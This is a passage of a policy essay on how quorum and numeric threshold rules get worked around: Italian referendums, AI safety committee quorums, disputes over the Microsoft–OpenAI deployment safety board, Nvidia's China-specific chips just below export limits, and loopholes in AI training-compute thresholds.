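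In Italy, a referendum can repeal a law only if more than half of eligible voters take part and more than half of the valid votes favour repeal. In April 1999, about 91% of votes favoured changing the electoral system, but the result didn't count because turnout was 49.6%. The change would have passed if another 0.5% of the electorate had voted, even if they had all voted no.

Opponents have campaigned openly for abstention. In 1991 the Socialist leader Bettino Craxi suggested that Italians go to the beach instead of voting on an electoral reform, but more than 60% voted. In 2005 the head of the Italian bishops' conference, Cardinal Camillo Ruini, urged Catholics to abstain from a vote on loosening fertility treatment rules, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. Members of the governing coalition encouraged abstention from the June 2025 votes on labour law and citizenship, and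 turnout was about 30%.

These campaigns didn't necessarily cause the low turnouts, because many Italians may not have cared about fertility law or labour contracts. The quorum has also become harder to reach, though it hasn't changed, because fewer Italians vote. When 90% of Italians voted in general elections, opponents of a referendum had to keep about 44% of the usual voters at home to cut turnout to 50%. At the 64% turnout of the 2022 election, they need to keep only 22% at home. In 2011, when voters cared about the questions, which included nuclear power and water supply, turnout reached nearly 55% and the repeals passed.

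Better evidence comes from comparing countries. Luís Aguiar-Conraria and Pedro Magalhães studied referendums from 1970 to 2007 in the countries that then made up the EU. In *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (2010), they estimated that a participation quorum increases abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with quorums may differ from the others in ways the study couldn't control for, but the effect is consistent with opponents staying away on purpose.

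Helios Herrera and Andrea Mattozzi explain how this could happen in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (2010). In their model, two groups work to get their own supporters to vote. Without a quorum, both have to mobilise, because the larger turnout wins. With a quorum, the opponents of a reform can save their effort and hope that too few people vote. The supporters then have to reach the quorum by themselves, and if that looks like too much effort, they may give up as well. Paradoxically, expected turnout exceeds the required level only if there is no requirement. To get a given turnout, a lawmaker would have to set the quorum at less than half of it, for example below 25% for a turnout of 50%. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead doesn't solve the problem, because Herrera and Mattozzi find that the two rules are essentially equivalent.

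The same tactic is easier on a small board, where members can better predict each other's votes. If a five-member safety committee has a quorum of four, two members who expect to lose three to two can block the decision by staying away. A missing quorum delays the release of a model if the company needs the committee's approval, but lets the release go ahead if the committee has to vote to stop it. Vacant seats have the same effect if the quorum is a share of all seats, so a chief executive can weaken a committee that has to vote to stop releases by filling its seats slowly. The committee could avoid this by counting absent members as votes against release.

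### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint deployment safety board to review major releases of OpenAI's models by either company. The dispute over the board is about what it got to see, not how its members voted.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider release after it learned of the tests. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released GPT-4-based technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it. After the article appeared,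 Microsoft acknowledged that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

Microsoft's correction settles the main factual question in Kokotajlo's favour but leaves open whether a small test should have needed approval. Microsoft could argue that a company has to try a product on some users before it knows what to submit for review. But the people in the test were members of the public, and a company that can avoid review by calling a release a test decides for itself when the rule applies.

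A second dispute took place inside OpenAI. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who later voted to fire him, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer didn't confirm this.

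OpenAI said in March 2024, summarizing an outside law firm's review, that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concern about product safety or security. Both accounts can be true, since directors can lose trust in an executive because of what he tells them about safety reviews without thinking that a particular product is dangerous. The directors found out about the missing approvals only because one of them asked for the documents. If the joint board had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, they wouldn't have needed Altman's account.

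## Chip designs and training choices of AI companies near the lines

Chips are the clearest evidence that AI companies design around numeric thresholds. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell chips above certain limits to China, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has repeatedly released versions for China that fall just below those limits. The limits and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can check how close each design comes. It is much harder to check how close AI models come to a threshold, because most developers don't publish how much compute they use.

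### How the government measures a chip

The main limit is on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800 either way. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

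The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence only if a chip reached 4,800 on an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Links to the chip's working memory didn't count towards the 600, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later slowed the links of its newer H100 to make the H800.

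Slower links hinder training when thousands of chips work on one model together, but evidently not by much. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped link speed as a criterion, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. The rule therefore covered the A800 and H800.

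With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If a manufacturer splits an 800 mm² design with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 but still has a density of 6. The 2023 rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers all three. A less advanced chip that needs 800 mm² to reach a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 2 and stays exempt.

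The rule also has a middle tier for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Under the 2023 rule, exporters could sell these to China if they notified the bureau first and it didn't object within 25 days.

### Nvidia's designs after 2023

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of 5,286, about 10% over the limit. Nvidia couldn't bring it down by removing only the circuits that do AI calculations, because their number is tied to the number of larger processing blocks on the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaker says Nvidia's RTX 4090D to use hamstrung GPU variant*. It had to disable whole blocks. The original has 128 and the Chinese version, the RTX 4090D, has 114, judging by the specifications in HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*.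 Since the clock speed stayed the same,

5,286 × 114 ÷ 128 ≈ 4,708

With 116 blocks the card would have had a TPP of 4,790 and still passed.

The 4090D would have failed the density test for data-centre chips, because its chip measures about 609 mm², which gives a density of 7.7. But the rule exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800, so the card's status depends partly on how Nvidia sells it. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* suggests that data centres could just buy 12% more cards. Matching 1,000 original 4090s would indeed take about 123 extra 4090Ds, which would cost roughly $225,000 at the launch price of $1,828.

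Nvidia made the H20 for data centres. It has a TPP of 2,368 and the same area as the H100, about 814 mm², but most of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. The rule includes the disabled parts in the area, so the H20's density is only 2.9. It therefore fell below the middle tier on both measures and needed neither a licence nor a notification.

The next gaming card, the RTX 5090D, has the same specifications as the original except for AI performance, which Nvidia cut by 29%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. The rule doesn't allow that assumption, so the TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750.

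| Chip for China | Limit | Chip's figure | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 GB/s between chips | 400 GB/s | 33% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,708 | 1.9% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,750 | 1.0% |

The unrestricted versions that Nvidia sold elsewhere show directly what it would have sold without a cutoff, whereas economists had to estimate what taxpayers would have done without one. All four are real responses, since Nvidia changed the chips themselves.

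The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its working memory. The 4090D kept all of the original 4090's 1,008 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters most when a model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 57 times a second at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, while the restricted H100 can read them 48 times at 3,350. The H20 could therefore write faster for a single user, although the H100 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more.

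### Whether a redesign is compliance

Nvidia said that it had designed the 4090D to comply fully with the controls and had consulted the government while developing it. On this view, a company that sells a chip at 4,708 when the limit is 4,800 has complied with the law, and officials who think 4,708 is too high can lower the limit.

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" so that Chinese customers could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as quoted in PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*. Officials wanted to keep China from training advanced models with military uses, and a chip 2% below the limit is almost as useful for such training as one just above it.

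Raimondo has a good case against the A800, which kept nearly everything the government was trying to restrict. Her case is weaker against the 4090D, because that card is 11% slower at what the government chose to measure and any limit will have some chip just below it. Her threat would also have made the limit more like a standard than a fixed rule, because no manufacturer could have relied on the number.

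In practice manufacturers could rely on it for more than a year. The bureau's rule revision several months after the 4090D came out affected neither that card nor the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*. But in April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20. Nvidia told investors that the new requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, and that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. The government reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

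### Case-by-case licences in 2026

In January 2026 the government stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for more powerful chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth had no limit before, and the new one is generous. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. That is almost seven times the H20's, so the policy change offered Nvidia far more than any redesign could.

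AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the new limit. Officials apparently fitted the limit to the chip, since the rule names the MI325X as an example of what it covers and applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States. The small gap is therefore not evidence of another redesign to avoid a limit.

The requirement that a chip already be on sale also stops manufacturers from designing a new one to fit the limits. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. A manufacturer can ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers.

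Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Case-by-case review gives officials the discretion that a fixed number is supposed to remove. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

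The bureau approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The buyers included companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added to the list only after their licences were approved. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). A limited number arrived in August, after China issued its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import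 licenses*, 2026). By then, shipments depended more on the two governments' licensing decisions than on any chip's TPP.

### What training-compute rules may fail to count

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold for models face a similar drafting problem, because a developer can improve a model in ways the compute total doesn't capture. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such methods under the 2023 executive order, the AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047, and proposes a clause to address each method.

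| Source of the improvement | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| More training of an existing model | None, but the law may not add it to the total | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Learning from another model, as in distillation | Up to tenfold | Cover the new model if the first one is covered, or divide the threshold by ten |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% | Cut the threshold to a half or a fifth |
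| More computing at the time of use | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per request | Add the equivalent amount to the training total |

The 15% figure comes with a derivation, which is unusual for a number in AI policy. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos relied on, a model's loss varied by about 1% through chance, so they looked for an improvement of 2% to be confident that a model had really got better. Loss falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, and

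0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4% more compute, which was rounded up to 15%. The figure corresponds to the smallest improvement that can be reliably detected and has no direct connection to danger.

They wanted a minimum because fine-tuning is so common. One website alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the minimum leaves a small gap. A developer could train a model with 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, then add 14% and reach 1.08 × 10^26 without crossing the threshold, because the added training would not count. California's SB 53 avoids this gap by counting all later training. This seems better, since only developers near the threshold need an exact total.

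Distillation is harder to deal with, because a new model trained on another model's answers isn't obviously a later modification of it. A company that distils its own frontier model may not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one, and a company that distils somebody else's model might have no obligations.

The clause that covers any model whose "teacher" is above the threshold would solve both problems without requiring an estimate of how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply it even if the developer never releases the teacher. The alternative, dividing the threshold by ten, is based on the upper end of the estimated savings. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold reduction. Some of the larger figures come from reinforcement learning instead of language models. Pistillo and Villalobos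 acknowledge that these experiments weren't designed to measure such savings.

The teacher clause could also be too broad, since it would cover a tiny phone model distilled from a leading one. New York's original RAISE Act avoided this with a $5 million cost threshold for distilled models, but the state later dropped the whole provision. Raising or removing the $5 million limit would have addressed complaints about that number while still partly closing the larger gap.

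Ansari considers computing at the time of use the gap that research has identified most clearly and law has addressed least. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would use it much to avoid a threshold, because it makes every request more expensive. Suppose an ordinary request costs a tenth of a cent and a thousandfold increase in computing raises that to a dollar. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, training with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves about $103 million, so the added cost of requests would exceed the savings after roughly 100 million of them.

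This reassurance is much weaker for rare and dangerous uses than for a popular product. Someone who needs only a few thousand difficult answers would pay a few thousand dollars. The proposed clause would also be awkward to apply, because customers often choose how long a model works on a problem. A model could be below the threshold when its developer releases it and above it when a customer changes a setting.

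### Whether developers already stay below the lines on purpose

Developers use all of these techniques for ordinary commercial reasons, so using them isn't evidence that a developer is avoiding a threshold. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a compute threshold encourages companies to fit their models under it without making them less dangerous. This is plausible, but the published figures don't show that it has happened.

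At the end of 2024, about 20 known models were above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and none was above 10^26. xAI's Grok 3 became the first known model to pass 10^26 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That was a month after President Trump revoked the executive order.

The delay before that crossing is also weak evidence that companies deliberately stayed below the line. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, one would have reached 10^26 around May 2024, nine months before Grok 3. With threefold growth, the date moves to September 2024, and the GPT-4 figure is itself an outside estimate. xAI also had to build a data centre and train the model before February 2025, so it almost certainly planned the run while the order was still in force.

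Hardware explains the timing at least as well. Clark's figure of 34.7 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations works out to 72 days on 20,000 Nvidia H100s, or about two weeks on 100,000, roughly the number xAI installed in 2024. Until companies had data centres of that size, such a run would have occupied most of their chips for months.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25, which is some evidence against widespread avoidance. Some developers may still have stopped short of it.

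Even without a law, better algorithms and the lower running costs of smaller models would keep many models below a threshold. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP fits this explanation as well as it fits avoidance. If Anthropic has already trained one model above the threshold, keeping the next one below it spares the company little more than a transparency report. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that has never crossed the threshold would avoid all the duties by staying below it, so researchers should look for avoidance at such companies first.

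Researchers can't tell whether developers deliberately stay below 10^26 by looking for bunching, since so few models are known that chance alone could easily put a few just below the threshold. The laws make this shortage of data worse because a developer below the compute threshold doesn't have to declare anything, whereas French firms declared their headcounts whether they had 49 employees or 51. The AI Act similarly requires a developer to notify the Commission only once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will.

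A legislature could fix this by requiring every developer that trains a model with more than, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP to report the total and how it was calculated, with no other duties attached. Even then, a report of 0.95 × 10^26 wouldn't show why the company stopped there. The best evidence would be the compute budget approved before the run, any later changes to it, and the chip logs. If the budget was 1.3 × 10^26 and the company cut it after its lawyers saw it, the threshold probably changed the model. The threshold did not change the model if the company never planned or paid for more than 0.95 × 10^26 and made that plan before the law was proposed.
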